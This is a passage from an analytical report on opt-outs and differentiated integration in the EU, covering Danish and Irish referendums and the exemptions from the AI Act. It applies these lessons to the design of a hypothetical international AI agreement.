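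The politicians were more critical of exclusions based on a state's inability to meet a policy's demands. Those from Southern, Central and Eastern Europe feared that richer members would shut their countries out of policies they wanted to join, and a Greek interviewee spoke of being "forced to be left out". Among the experts surveyed, by contrast, 77.9 per cent strongly supported temporary arrangements for states that were not yet able to take part, but only 45.3 per cent strongly supported lasting opt-outs for unwilling ones. People who might be excluded apparently see more clearly that others decide whether they are "not yet able". In an AI agreement, a poor state would have reason to ask for entry criteria it could meet.

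The politicians largely agreed with the theorists on remedies. They wanted every policy to stay open on clear terms, with all members consulted in the Council but only participants voting there. In the European Parliament, however, they wanted every member to vote, because the Parliament represents citizens of the whole Union. According to Bellamy and colleagues, they also agreed that Article 2 should allow no exemptions. Such interviews are better at showing which arguments politicians find persuasive than at measuring how many hold each view.

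### Whose consent an AI agreement would have

Cheneval and Schimmelfennig limit their theory to liberal democracies, and Bellamy and Kröger expect each country's citizens to approve the terms under their own constitution. A worldwide AI agreement would include unelected governments. Such a government can bind its state by signing a treaty, but its signature is poor evidence of what its people want. Elected governments can also misjudge their voters, which is one reason some have put opt-outs to a popular vote, but their voters can at least remove them afterwards.

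The consent argument therefore fails at its first step for an unelected government. Other states may still have practical reasons to grant it an opt-out. If it will make its promise on nuclear launches only in exchange for one, the promise protects people everywhere, whoever authorised it. But the other members owe its refusals less respect as expressions of a people's values, especially when they concern how it treats its own population. If the camera state were a dictatorship, nobody could tell whether its people wanted the cameras or only its police did.

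Minorities raise a related problem inside democracies. Suppose most voters in the camera state support live facial recognition, while an ethnic minority that the police often stop opposes it. The opt-out then has only the majority's consent. Nicolaïdis allows that one state may contain several peoples, and that some people identify with none or with more than one. She favours moving power to the common level when this strengthens local groups such as minorities. Cheneval and Schimmelfennig assume that democratic peoples already recognise their minorities when they join. Their argument depends heavily on that assumption, because a minority with secure rights at home has much less need of a treaty.

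Minorities lose votes in every democracy, so a minority's opposition does not by itself invalidate an opt-out. The strength of its objection depends on whether the commitment protects it from the majority. If a country opts out of commitment (e), which restricts companion chatbots for children, parents who wanted the restrictions can still keep the chatbots away from their own children. People who object to police cameras, however, have no way to exempt themselves. The majority's consent is therefore a weak reason for making a commitment optional when the commitment exists to protect people from their own state.

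### Whether universal values can be optional

A government that believes live facial recognition violates a human right will find it odd to let other governments opt out of the ban, because people in those countries would have the same right.

Part of the answer is that governments can share a value but disagree about the rules for protecting it. Two governments can both accept a right to privacy, for example, but differ on whether the police may use live facial recognition to find a kidnapped child. Bellamy and Kröger make a similar point about duties they call "morally mandatory", such as action on climate change. Every state must act, but not always through the common scheme, and what it owes may depend on its means. The core of an AI agreement could likewise include a duty to protect people from arbitrary surveillance, and let each state choose between banning live facial recognition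 and requiring a judge's permission for each use.

This works only if the choices protect the value. A state that accepted the duty but let its police scan every crowd without limits would have opted out of the value itself, and someone would need to be able to tell it so.

The EU can refuse an opt-out from Article 2 on the ground that its members accepted democracy and human rights as conditions of entry. A new AI agreement would lack this advantage, because its parties would be deciding on their shared values for the first time and any of them could refuse to sign. If told that a value was universal, a government could answer that it belonged only to the states that wrote the draft. The other governments could then drop the value from the core, or keep it and lose that government's signature. The consent argument does not settle this choice, because it supports a people's right to decline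 a rule without showing which rules are important enough to insist on.

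## Capacity and sovereignty opt-outs, and why some become permanent

In the imaginary agreement, the poor state needs time to build a testing laboratory, so it would get a capacity-based opt-out, which exempts or excludes a state because it cannot yet carry out a rule. The camera state wants to keep live facial recognition permanently, so it would get a sovereignty-based opt-out, which exempts a state because it does not want to give up a power. In the EU, capacity-based opt-outs from the treaties have mostly lapsed within about ten years, while sovereignty-based ones have tended to stay. How negotiators wrote the opt-outs seems to affect how long they last about as much as why states wanted them.

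### Enlargement and treaty reform

*Instrumental and Constitutional Differentiation in the European Union* (Schimmelfennig and Winzen, 2014) distinguishes two logics behind the exemptions in EU treaty law. Instrumental differentiation comes with enlargement and has economic motives. Old members worry about cheap labour and the cost of subsidies, and new members worry about expensive standards. Constitutional differentiation comes with treaty reforms that give the Union new powers. Governments that object on principle, or fear that their voters will, ask to stay out. Their objections concern "core state powers", such as the army, the police, the courts and the currency.

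Schimmelfennig and Winzen (2016) also studied the countries that joined in 2004 and 2007, in *Eastern Enlargement and Differentiated Integration*. They found that the eight Central and Eastern European countries that joined in 2004 began with six treaty exemptions each, except Slovenia, which had five. Two exemptions benefited the new members by letting them keep subsidising some industries and restricting land sales to foreigners. The other four kept them out of things they wanted: the euro, the Schengen area, and the freedom to work and to sell services anywhere in the Union. By 2013, only some countries' exclusion from the euro and a few of the rules on land and property remained.

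An arrangement based on capacity can therefore help a country or penalize it, and poorer countries do not always get the helpful kind. The eastern newcomers to the EU were poorer on average than Greece, Portugal and Spain, yet started with far fewer exemptions from ordinary EU laws. Schimmelfennig and Winzen suggest that the newcomers lacked the bargaining power to get more.

### What the researchers counted

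The comparison of ordinary laws uses the EUDIFF2 data set. The treaty findings come from EUDIFF1, which records, year by year, whether each article of the EU treaties binds each member state. Its latest version covers 1952 to 2020, according to Winzen. An exemption counts if it lasts at least a year.

In *Vertragsentwicklung und Differenzierung in der europäischen Integration* (2014), Winzen and Schimmelfennig count a state's exemptions from the same policy as one case if they begin in the same year. Staying out of Schengen can therefore count as one case even when it involves 175 articles.

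Exemptions look much more extensive when counted by article. Until the end of the 1980s, only 1 or 2 per cent of treaty articles exempted any member. The figure was about 10 per cent after the Maastricht Treaty and about 43 per cent in 2013. An article counts even if only one state is exempt, and large policies such as Schengen account for much of the percentage, so the 2013 figure does not mean that members were avoiding 43 per cent of their obligations.

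A better measure is how often states stayed out when they could have. Winzen and Schimmelfennig's *Explaining differentiation in European Union treaties* (2016) counts each combination of a treaty, a policy area and a country as one opportunity. From Maastricht to Croatia's accession two decades later, treaty reforms offered 1,654 opportunities, and states used 73 (4.4 per cent). Accession treaties offered 420, and 88 (21 per cent) led to an exemption or exclusion, whether or not the new member had asked for it.

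In treaty reforms, every opt-out concerned core state powers. Among the twelve states that were already members at Maastricht, the clearest predictor was national identity, measured by the share of people who told pollsters they felt only national and not European. Moving from the weakest identity to the strongest raised the probability of an opt-out by about 15 percentage points, though the true effect could be a little under ten. Among new members, poverty seemed to matter more. The poorest were around 20 percentage points more likely than the richest to be left partly outside a market policy. That estimate is shaky because it rests largely on comparing Austria, Finland and Sweden, which joined in 1995, with the much poorer countries that joined later.

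In the reported data, exemptions from accession treaties expire faster on average than those from treaty reforms. Part of this difference follows from how accession treaties are written, since they call their exemptions transitional and usually give them an end date.

### The same shift in ordinary laws

Sovereignty has also become a more common motive for exemptions from ordinary EU laws. *From capacity to sovereignty* (Winzen, 2016) examines the reasons for these exemptions since the 1970s. They used to help relatively poor countries that could not keep up. More recently, wealthy members with strong national identities have used them to keep the Union out of core state powers. The share of new laws with exemptions did not grow over this period, so the reasons for exemptions appear to have changed more than how common they are.

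An AI agreement that looks uniform when it is signed may not stay that way. Duttle and colleagues found that, on average, only 38 per cent of the exemptions from a law were there at the start. The figure reached 66 per cent after seven years and 75 per cent after eleven. A further 17 per cent of new laws exempted nobody at first but allowed states to obtain an exemption later.

### What happens if nobody acts

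Whether an exemption lasts depends a good deal on what happens when every government does nothing.

| Arrangement | If nobody acts | What it takes to change that |
|---|---|---|
| Transition period in an accession treaty | The exemption ends on its date | A new agreement to prolong it |
| Opt-out in a treaty protocol | The exemption continues | A decision by the exempt state, or a treaty change that all members ratify |
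| Duty to adopt the euro, with no date | The country stays outside | The country has to meet the entry conditions and apply |
| Exclusion of a new member from Schengen | The exclusion continues | Consent from all the governments that have a veto |

The euro best shows why an opt-out's motive should be considered separately from its legal wording. The Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland could not adopt the euro when they joined the EU because they did not meet the conditions. They were obliged to adopt it later, but no treaty set a date, and in the meantime their governments became reluctant. By 2016, Schimmelfennig and Winzen could no longer tell whether the euro area was keeping these countries out or they preferred not to enter. An opt-out based on capacity had become one based on sovereignty without anyone having to decide on the change.

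Exclusions can also outlast the reasons for them. *Attitudes of national decision-makers towards differentiated integration in the European Union* (Telle, Badulescu and Fernandes, 2022) cites Bulgaria, Croatia and Romania, which were still outside Schengen although technical assessments had found them ready. A single member's veto could keep a country out. Croatia joined Schengen in 2023, but Bulgaria and Romania became full participants only in 2025, 18 years after joining the EU. For the study, researchers in all 27 member states also searched parliamentary debates, speeches and government programmes from 2004 to 2019 for views on differentiation. Politicians in countries with long involuntary exclusions viewed both temporary and permanent differentiation more negatively than others did, apparently because long waits discredit the promise that every country will eventually be admitted.

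Sovereignty-based opt-outs can also last because the veto that helps a government obtain one during treaty negotiations lets it block any later attempt to take it back. A candidate for membership, by contrast, usually needs the EU's market more than the EU needs its market, so it accepts dates and exclusions that an existing member could refuse.

The motive for sovereignty opt-outs also fades more slowly. A country can train inspectors in a few years, but the share of its people who identify only with their nation tends to be stable.

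Joining also gets harder with time, because participants keep adding rules and a latecomer has to accept a body of law that it had little part in writing. Earlier opt-outs also lead to new ones. When the Lisbon Treaty changed the rules on monetary policy, Winzen and Schimmelfennig recorded eleven new exemptions, all for countries that were already outside the euro. Schimmelfennig and Winzen (2019), in *Grand Theories, Differentiated Integration*, likewise found that existing exemptions made further ones more likely in treaties made between 1992 and 2016. Some of these exemptions are nearly automatic, since a country without the euro has little reason to accept new rules for running it, but they still move the country further from full membership without anyone choosing that.

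"Permanent" here means only that no end is scheduled. Britain dropped its exemption from the social policy rules after a change of government in 1997, and Denmark gave up its defence opt-out after a referendum in 2022. Britain's other opt-outs ended when it left the EU, which is one reason Schimmelfennig and Tekin found fewer exemptions in 2023.

### Outsiders that take part anyway

A state can keep a legal opt-out for decades and still join much of the policy by other means. Jachtenfuchs, Genschel and Migliorati (2022), in *Report on patterns of variation in DI*, looked at the agencies, funds and other shared resources that the EU created for money, defence, policing and borders from the early 1990s to 2020. They identified 81 such initiatives in areas where Denmark, Ireland, Sweden or the United Kingdom had stayed out, which gave the four states 181 opportunities to take part despite their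 formal status. The states used 73 per cent of these opportunities. Ireland used 89 per cent, the United Kingdom 76, Denmark 65 and Sweden 57, although Sweden had only seven opportunities.

Some of these states rejoined through separate agreements, as Denmark did to keep working with the EU's police agency, Europol. In other cases, the EU based a new scheme on a part of the treaties that had no opt-outs. Denmark could join the European Defence Fund while it still had its defence opt-out because the fund was legally based on single market rules. During the debt crisis, Denmark, Sweden and the United Kingdom helped guarantee loans to euro countries through a fund based on the common EU budget.

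The 73 per cent figure probably exaggerates how much opt-outs weaken over time. Many of the police and justice bodies date from a time when decisions in that area required unanimity. The working paper notes that Denmark, Ireland and the United Kingdom then took part by default, since they could veto whatever they disliked. Paying into an agency is also a smaller step than accepting the laws it serves. The loans to euro countries, for example, did not bring Sweden any closer to giving up the krona.

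Jachtenfuchs and colleagues explain the pattern by comparing how much exclusion harms each side. If it harms both, the participants offer a way in and the outsider takes it. If it harms only the outsider, the outsider has to accept poor terms or stay away. If it harms only the participants, they invite the outsider and it declines, as with the euro. If it harms neither side much, they leave things as they are. In the published version, *Differentiated integration as symbolic politics?*, Genschel, Jachtenfuchs and Migliorati (2023) argue that the main consequence of opt-outs from core state powers may be that outsiders return by other routes.

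Winzen and Schimmelfennig summarise research by the political scientist Rebecca Adler-Nissen, published between 2008 and 2011, which found that informal norms and daily practice in the EU's institutions softened the formal divisions that opt-outs create. Officials from states with opt-outs worked around the opt-outs to stay involved. *Insider, outsider, or both?* (Schilin and Schramm, 2025) examines why states' conduct departs from their formal position as insiders or outsiders.

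This helps cooperation but complicates the argument from consent. If voters have chosen to stay out of a policy and their officials then find another way to take part, the opt-out protects the voters' choice less than it appears to. A separate agreement that parliament debates and approves is easier to defend than an understanding between diplomats.

### Probation for new EU members

In autumn 2026, EU governments were discussing terms for new members that would last much longer than earlier ones. On 6 October, the European Commission published a plan, "Preparing for a wider Union". According to EUalive's *Commission sets out how the EU would absorb new members* (2026), the plan would let candidates join parts of the single market and other policies before membership if they were ready and able to enforce the rules. They would also have to align with EU foreign policy, including sanctions,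 and the EU could withdraw their access.

The plan would also strengthen the safeguard clauses in accession treaties, which let the EU take protective measures against a new member that fails to apply common rules. Governments could previously activate these clauses for three years. The Commission wanted a much longer period and a new safeguard against serious breaches of the values in Article 2, such as democracy and the rule of law.

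Euronews' *EU begins talks on tougher safeguards for newcomers* (2026) reported that member states took up the idea in late October, with Montenegro first in line. Their ambassadors were considering whether the Commission's proposal was a "credible basis" for Montenegro's entry, according to The New Union Post's *EU members discuss safeguard clauses for new accessions* (2026). By mid-November, Ireland, as Council chair, had proposed cutting the probation period from 15 years to ten, with a possible extension of five. Euronews' *EU countries weigh shorter probation period for newcomers* (2026) reported that governments were still divided over whether to allow the suspension of voting rights and how to trigger the measures. On 19 November, Euronews' *EU moves towards 10-year probation period for new members* (2026) reported that the EU was moving towards the ten-year version. That version would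 bind Montenegro only as part of an accession treaty, which every member state has to ratify.

Insiders impose these restrictions, and only some of them concern capacity. A clause on the single market covers a country that may not yet have enough competent inspectors, while the safeguard on values is meant for a future government that could respect the courts but chooses not to. A ten-year wait will not prevent that choice, though the threat of losing money or votes may deter it.

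Probation would also carry some of a candidate country's weakness into membership, especially if the other members could suspend its vote. Newcomers have usually been weakest before they join. Once inside, they vote on new laws, and Schimmelfennig and Winzen found much less discrimination in the laws adopted after the 2004 and 2007 enlargements than in the accession treaties. Probation does have an end date, which the exclusions from Schengen lacked, but how much that helps depends on who can grant the five extra years and on what evidence.

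### Grace periods for states without laboratories

Temporary exemptions suit an AI agreement because it would be new for all its members. The EU-funded research project InDivEU concluded that differentiation works best for new members and at the launch of new policies, according to CORDIS's *Charting the many paths to integration with the EU*. It works less well for shared values and for moving money between states, so the findings support opt-outs on testing more than opt-outs on facial recognition or the research fund.

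For the poor state, the duty to test and secure AI models under (b) should begin automatically on a fixed date, as developing countries' obligations did when their grace period under the Montreal Protocol ended. The other members should be able to postpone that date only once, by a vote after an outside review. Otherwise the poor state could keep putting off the duty, as the Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland did with adopting the euro.

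Setting a deadline without helping the government comply would only lead to a breach. The other members could pay for training, lend evaluators or share a regional laboratory, and in the meantime accept test results from another member's laboratory. A government that says it has no evaluators but declines an offer of them probably has a reason other than capacity for opting out.

Ten years is a long time in AI, so the exemption could end on the fixed date or when a company starts training an advanced model in the country, whichever comes first. A country with no companies building such models has nothing to test under (b), so its lack of a laboratory does little harm until a large developer moves in. While the exemption lasts, the poor state should have a seat on the body that writes the testing standards.

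Its partners might also want to exclude it from sensitive research under (f) until it can protect that research from theft, which would be reasonable. But if each member had a veto over lifting the exclusion, one government could keep the poor state out for reasons unrelated to security. It would be safer to publish the criteria, have technical experts assess the state, and admit it once it passes unless a majority of members votes against it.

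### Exemptions for security services

Many governments will want to keep their armies and intelligence services out of any AI agreement, and the Council of Europe's convention already allows an exemption for national security. Such exemptions closely follow the constitutional logic, since they concern core state powers, governments demand them before signing, and neither training nor money will remove the reason for them. A security service that can afford the best evaluators may still refuse to let foreigners see its models.

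The most direct way to end such an exemption is to have it expire, say every five years, unless the national parliament votes to renew it. Renewal could become routine, as it has for many emergency powers, but a minister would still have to defend the exemption in public each time, whereas an opt-out in a protocol can last indefinitely without anyone mentioning it. If a government with a veto rejects an expiry date, negotiators could ask for a narrower exemption that names the purposes it covers, together with a right for the state to accept individual duties later without reopening the treaty. A blanket exemption for the armed forces would make commitment (a) meaningless, since they launch the nuclear weapons.

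The losses from exclusion suggest which security exemptions would gradually end. If members exchanged warnings about stolen AI models, an exempt intelligence service would want to receive them and the others would want its information, so both sides would have reason to bring it in. An exemption from testing military models would be harder to end, because the exempt state avoids delay and keeps its secrets while its neighbours bear part of the risk if a model fails. The neighbours could make staying out less attractive by sharing the warnings only with states that accept some form of inspection. For live facial recognition, neither side loses much when the camera state stays outside, so its opt-out from (d) would probably last until its own voters or courts ended it.

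## Referendums behind national opt-outs

Danish voters have ended one of their country's EU opt-outs and kept two others. These votes put the argument from consent into practice, since voters decided for themselves whether to accept a common policy. Irish and Swedish voters have also rejected EU plans, but neither country gained a legal opt-out as a result.

### Denmark from 1992 to 2022

On 2 June 1992, Danes rejected the Maastricht Treaty by 50.7 per cent to 49.3. The margin was 46,847 votes on a turnout of 83.1 per cent, according to Statistics Denmark's *Folkeafstemningen den 2. juni 1992* (1992). Under the Danish constitution, voters strike down a bill only if most of those voting oppose it and the opponents make up at least 30 per cent of the electorate. No voters made up 41.7 per cent of the electorate. All twelve member states had to ratify the treaty, so the Danish result stopped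 it from taking effect in any of them.

A vote against a whole treaty does not show which parts people dislike, so Danish politicians had to work that out. On 30 October, Denmark sent the other members a paper with seven concerns, which ranged from defence and the single currency to unemployment and openness in EU decision-making. At a summit in Edinburgh that December, the European Council (1992), the meeting of the members' leaders, adopted a decision that applied only to Denmark. The Edinburgh Agreement, as it became known, covered four areas:

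- **The single currency.** Denmark would stay out and keep its own monetary policy.
- **Defence.** Denmark would take no part in EU decisions and actions with defence implications, but would not stop the others from cooperating more closely.
- **Justice and home affairs.** Denmark would take part fully while this remained cooperation between governments. Any later transfer of sovereignty would need either five-sixths of the Danish parliament or a parliamentary majority and a referendum.
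- **Citizenship.** EU citizenship would not take the place of national citizenship.

These "four opt-outs" gave Denmark less than the name suggests. The citizenship section was a clarification and did not release Denmark from any duty. Pedersen, Beach and colleagues (2023) point out in *Danish defense opt-out referendum, 1 June 2022* that Denmark already had the right to stay out of the single currency under a protocol to the Maastricht Treaty. There was also no common defence policy yet to stay out of.

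The legal form mattered because the other governments did not want to ratify the treaty again. John Major, the British prime minister, who chaired the summit, said that the decision was legally binding and required no change to the treaty (John Major Archive, *Mr Major’s Joint Doorstep Interview with M Jacques Delors*, 1992). When a member of the British parliament later asked who had signed it, Major answered that nobody had, but that it was still an agreement in international law on how to interpret and apply the treaty (Hansard, 1993). Denmark could give up all or part of its special terms at any time, and would then have to apply every EU measure in force in that area.

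According to Statistics Denmark, Danes approved the Maastricht Treaty and the Edinburgh Agreement together on 18 May 1993, with 56.7 per cent in favour and a turnout of 86.5 per cent. On 28 September 2000, they rejected the euro by 53.2 per cent to 46.8.

By the next vote, on 3 December 2015, the justice opt-out excluded Denmark from far more than it had in 1993, because later treaties had moved most justice cooperation into ordinary EU law. The government wanted to exchange the opt-out for a right to join justice laws case by case. Six parties with more than 60 per cent of the seats in parliament recommended a yes vote, according to openDemocracy's *A vote of no confidence*, but 53.1 per cent of voters said no. The immediate result was that Denmark would have to leave the police agency Europol after 17 years (Rychla, 2015, *Danes vote ‘NO’ in EU justice opt-out referendum*). Denmark later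 negotiated the separate agreement that lets it keep working with the agency.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 led to Denmark's referendum on its defence opt-out, which had kept the country out of EU military cooperation on 235 occasions since 1993. Parliament passed the bill to end the opt-out by 80 votes to 19, and on 1 June 66.9 per cent of voters approved it, on a turnout of 65.8 per cent, according to Statistics Denmark's *Folkeafstemningen den 1. juni 2022* (2022).

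Danes had not become keener on integration between 2015 and 2022. In surveys from both years, Pedersen and colleagues found that a majority did not want "more EU". They think voters accepted defence cooperation because it requires unanimity, so Denmark would keep a veto. They warn against expecting the same result for the euro and justice opt-outs, because giving those up would mean accepting decisions that Denmark could not veto.

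### Irish guarantees and Sweden's missing opt-out

Ireland holds a referendum when an EU treaty requires a change to its constitution. In June 2001, 54 per cent of voters rejected the Treaty of Nice, which prepared the EU's institutions for enlargement, on a turnout of only 35 per cent. Many opponents feared for Ireland's military neutrality. A year later, the government declared that Irish troops would join EU missions only with a UN mandate and the approval of the government and parliament, and the other EU leaders confirmed that the treaty did not require more. In a second referendum in October 2002, 63 per cent of voters approved a constitutional amendment that allowed Ireland to ratify the treaty but barred it from joining an EU common defence.

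Irish voters rejected the Lisbon Treaty in June 2008 by 53 per cent to 47. The other EU members then guaranteed that the treaty did not affect Irish law on abortion, Irish control over tax or Irish neutrality, and later put these guarantees into a protocol. In a second referendum in October 2009, 67 per cent voted yes.

The guarantees did not change Ireland's obligations, since they mostly stated that the treaty did not do what opponents feared. The governments went further in one concession, dropping a plan to shrink the European Commission so that every country would keep a commissioner.

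According to *Differentiated Integration in the EMU*, only Britain and Denmark negotiated opt-outs from the euro, so Sweden took on the duty to adopt it when it joined the EU in 1995, after a referendum on membership. In an advisory referendum in September 2003, 56 per cent of those voting rejected the euro. One condition for adopting the euro is two years in an exchange-rate mechanism that countries join voluntarily. Sweden does not qualify because it has never joined the mechanism, and the other members have not tried to force it to join.

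The legal difference between Denmark and Sweden has little to do with how closely they follow the euro. Denmark has an opt-out but ties the krone to the euro, while Sweden has none and lets the krona float. Swedish voters lack security because their exemption lasts only as long as their politicians respect the referendum result and the rest of the EU tolerates Sweden staying out.

### Public opinion after an opt-out

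If opt-outs respect a people's consent, citizens might be expected to notice. *Does differentiated integration improve citizens’ assessment of the European Union?*, by Schimmelfennig and Schraff, tests this using the Danish referendum of 2015. Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey, happened to be interviewing Danes both before and after the vote, and asked whether they felt that their voice counted in the EU. The paper uses regression discontinuity to compare Danes who answered shortly before the vote with those who answered shortly after it. If the two groups are otherwise alike, the vote explains the difference between them.

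Danes interviewed after the vote scored 0.35 points higher on a four-point scale, which Schimmelfennig and Schraff convert to 8.75 percentage points. The rise was 12.5 points among supporters of Eurosceptic fringe parties, while supporters of pro-European mainstream parties, whose side had lost, did not change significantly. Schimmelfennig and Schraff found no such rise in other countries, and Danes did not feel more influential in Danish politics after the vote. The effect therefore seems to come from the vote and to concern the EU in particular.

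The researchers had expected this difference between winners and losers. Mainstream voters regularly see their parties govern and the EU develop roughly as they wish, so one lost referendum does little damage, whereas Eurosceptics are used to losing. The researchers think the result itself probably raised the Eurosceptics' scores, since everyone had known for months that there would be a vote, but they cannot use the data to separate the effect of winning from the effect of being asked.

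The finding about the losers is weaker than it looks because the study sorts people by party rather than by how they voted. Parties with over 60 per cent of the seats backed a yes that won 47 per cent of the vote, so many of the supporters counted as losers must have voted no and been on the winning side. The comparison also covers only the period around the vote, so the effect may have faded within months. The researchers urge caution about a single case and add that Denmark was a hard place to find any effect, since Danes already felt influential and had lived with opt-outs for decades.

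Vergioglou and Hegewald (2023), in *From causes to consequences*, studied more countries using the synthetic control method, which compares a country after an event with a combination of other countries that had followed the same trend before it. Support for the EU rose when a country received an opt-out or entered a policy from which it had been excluded. It fell when other member states refused a requested opt-out, as they did with the Czech Republic over the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, or kept a country out against its will, as they did with Bulgaria and Romania over Schengen. Preliminary results in Vergioglou's conference paper *Expectation vs. Reality* show the same pattern for trust in EU institutions. Citizens therefore seem to reward the EU when their country gets the opt-out or entry it asked for.

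Malang and Schraff (2024), in *How differentiated integration shapes the constraining dissensus*, examined opt-outs from EU treaties between 1994 and 2018, excluding exemptions that came with accession. They matched countries that had just obtained an opt-out with similar countries that had not. They used a Eurobarometer question that asked people how fast they would like Europe to be built, from 1 (standing still) to 7 (as fast as possible), which measures support for further integration rather than approval of the EU. After an opt-out, the average answer fell by 0.13 points, about a quarter of a standard deviation, and national parties became more Eurosceptic. Both effects were clear for two years, after which the estimates were too uncertain to judge.

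Malang and Schraff conclude that opt-outs create demand for more opt-outs. They cite Britain, which obtained new exemptions in more years than any other member and then left. One weakness of their method is that it gives famous and obscure opt-outs the same weight. Another is that they had to estimate many missing survey results, although the drop also appeared when they used only the 15 older members, where fewer were missing. Moreover, Danes and Swedes came to want faster integration over the whole period.

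The studies are compatible, because a Dane can feel that the EU listened and still want it to slow down. For the argument from consent, whether people feel they had a say matters more than whether they want the EU to slow down. But a government that grants an opt-out in the hope of winning over sceptics will probably be disappointed.

### Whether voters answer the question

Pedersen and colleagues interviewed 1,249 Danish voters in April 2022 and again after the referendum, and concluded that most had voted on the issue itself and not on the government's popularity. This mostly contradicts the criticism that voters use referendums to punish the government or to express a general mood. By the end, 67 per cent thought they had enough information, up from 45 per cent.

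Voters did decide on broader grounds than the question on the ballot. Among yes voters, 39 per cent called solidarity with their neighbours' foreign and security policies a very important reason, while only 9.5 per cent said the same of taking part in EU military missions, the main practical consequence. Among no voters, 34.4 per cent called distrust of politicians very important, and 44.3 per cent said the same of uncertainty about what a yes would bring. The evidence for the critics' view is stronger in Ireland, where no voters polled after the 2008 vote most often said they had rejected the treaty because they did not know enough about it.

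A voter who rejects a commitment because nobody has explained it has still refused consent. Deciding what negotiators should do next is harder, because better information may change the voter's answer, and finding out means holding another vote.

### Second votes

Denmark voted twice on Maastricht, and Ireland voted twice on both Nice and Lisbon. To opponents, this looks like a government repeating the question until it gets the answer it wants. The record of no votes in the three countries is more mixed:

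| No vote | Did it stop the other members? | Second vote on the same matter |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark, Maastricht Treaty, 1992 | Yes | After 11 months |
| Denmark, euro, 2000 | No | None |
| Ireland, Treaty of Nice, 2001 | Yes | After 16 months |
| Sweden, euro, 2003 | No | None |
| Ireland, Lisbon Treaty, 2008 | Yes | After 16 months |
| Denmark, justice opt-out, 2015 | No | None |

Governments held a second referendum when a no vote stopped the rest of the EU from going ahead, but accepted the result when it only kept their own country out. An opt-out therefore makes a no vote more likely to stand, because the other members can proceed and have less reason to press for another vote.

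Defenders of the second votes point out that turnout rose each time and that voters had new assurances. For Nice, no votes hardly changed, at around 530,000, while yes votes doubled from about 453,000 to 906,000. The government won by bringing out people who had stayed at home the first time. On Lisbon, no votes fell by more than a quarter, which means many people must have changed their minds or stayed away, though the financial crisis had by then made EU membership look safer.

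Svensson (1994), in *The Danish Yes to Maastricht and Edinburgh*, called the Maastricht votes "a virtual experiment in direct democracy". However, only rejections were revisited. French voters approved Maastricht in 1992 with only 51 per cent in favour, and nobody suggested that they vote again. When French and Dutch voters rejected the EU's draft constitution in 2005, governments moved much of its content into the Lisbon Treaty and did not hold another referendum in either country. By holding second votes, the Danish and Irish governments at least openly acknowledged that they needed voters' agreement.

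### Costs for other peoples

In 1992, a small majority of Danish voters held up the Maastricht Treaty for eleven other countries, some of which had referendums or parliamentary majorities in favour. Irish voters' rejection of the Lisbon Treaty in 2008 changed the planned size of the Commission for countries whose voters had never objected to it. Both Denmark and Ireland won concessions by refusing, which gave other electorates a reason to try the same.

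In the Edinburgh Agreement, Denmark addressed the first of these costs by promising not to obstruct closer defence cooperation and by giving up chairing the EU's work on such matters. The other member states still had to run their missions without Danish soldiers, but this burden was modest and they accepted it knowingly. If the burden had been heavier, Lord's objection that neighbours have not consented to the costs of an opt-out would apply, however many Danes had voted for the opt-out. In the imaginary AI agreement, a referendum would strengthen the camera state's claim to decide how its own police work much more than it would strengthen a state's case for refusing to secure dangerous models against theft.

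### A popular vote on an AI commitment

No country is known to have held a national referendum on an international AI commitment. Statistics Denmark's *Referendums* lists none for Denmark, which has voted on EU matters more often than most member states. The European votes still suggest what a referendum on AI would need for its result to count as consent.

The referendum question should concern one commitment. If the camera state put all six commitments to a single vote and lost, its negotiators would have to guess what voters had meant, as the Danes did in 1992. If the vote were only on (d), the ban on live facial recognition by police, they would know. Separate votes on all six would go too far, because voters could then keep all the benefits without accepting any of the burdens.

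Voters should also know what their country would lose by staying out. In 2015, Danes knew that a no vote put their country's place in Europol at risk, but the two sides disagreed about whether Denmark could get a separate agreement instead, and nobody could settle that before the vote. Members of an AI agreement could avoid this uncertainty by deciding in advance what outsiders would lose, such as access to shared research or a vote on technical standards. They could not promise to predict the consequences of the technology itself, because a vote to opt out of testing rules would also apply to models that did not exist yet.

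Voters need a way to revisit the decision because an opt-out's scope can change after the vote. Denmark's defence opt-out applied to almost nothing at first, and its justice opt-out now covers some of the EU's rules on police use of AI, which no voter in 1993 could have had in mind. The Edinburgh Agreement allowed Denmark to give up its opt-outs at any time but included no right to take them back. Such an arrangement gives cautious voters a reason to keep an opt-out, because they can give it up later but would struggle to get it back.

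An AI agreement could schedule the next referendum in advance, perhaps for five years later, regardless of the result. Supporters of a commitment could not then call a new vote just because they had lost, and opponents would know they would have another chance to reverse a yes vote. The other members would have to accept that a country might leave a commitment as well as join it, which is easier for police cameras than for the security of AI models.

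## The Danish and Irish opt-outs from the EU AI Act

Denmark and Ireland already have an opt-out like the one the camera state wants in the imaginary agreement. The EU's AI Act restricts live facial recognition by police, but the restriction does not bind these two countries. Neither government negotiated its opt-out with AI in mind. Denmark's goes back to its 1992 vote on the Maastricht Treaty. Ireland's began in the 1997 Amsterdam Treaty, where it covered matters such as immigration and asylum, and the Lisbon Treaty extended it to policing and criminal justice in 2009.

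### The rules that do not bind them

The preamble to the AI Act records both exemptions. The European Commission's *Recital 40* gives the passage on Ireland, and the European Commission's *Recital 41* gives the one on Denmark. They list the same provisions:

| Provision | What it requires | What the exemption covers |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5(1)(d) | Nobody may use AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime from profiling or personality traits alone | The use of such systems |
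| Article 5(1)(g) | Nobody may use biometric data, such as face scans, to infer a person's race, religion, political opinions or similar traits | Use in police and criminal justice work |
| Article 5(1)(h) | Police may not use live facial recognition or similar tools to identify people in public places, except for a few serious purposes | The whole ban |
| Article 5(2) to (6) | For the permitted live uses, police need a national law and prior authorisation, and must report on what they do | All of these conditions |
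| Article 26(10) | Police who search recorded images for a suspect must request authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours | The whole duty |

The Act bans both the sale and the use of crime prediction systems, but the recitals exempt only their use. A Danish police force could therefore use such a system without breaking the Act, but no company could lawfully sell it one. Read literally, the Act would also stop the force from building its own, because it bans putting such a system into service, even for one's own use. The same applies to the ban on biometric categorisation. The Act bans only the use of live identification, so the exemption removes that ban entirely.

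### How a data protection clause came to cover police cameras

Most of the AI Act rests on the EU's treaty power to regulate the single market, and those parts bind all 27 members. The limits on police listed in the table rest instead on Article 16 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU make rules on personal data, including face scans.

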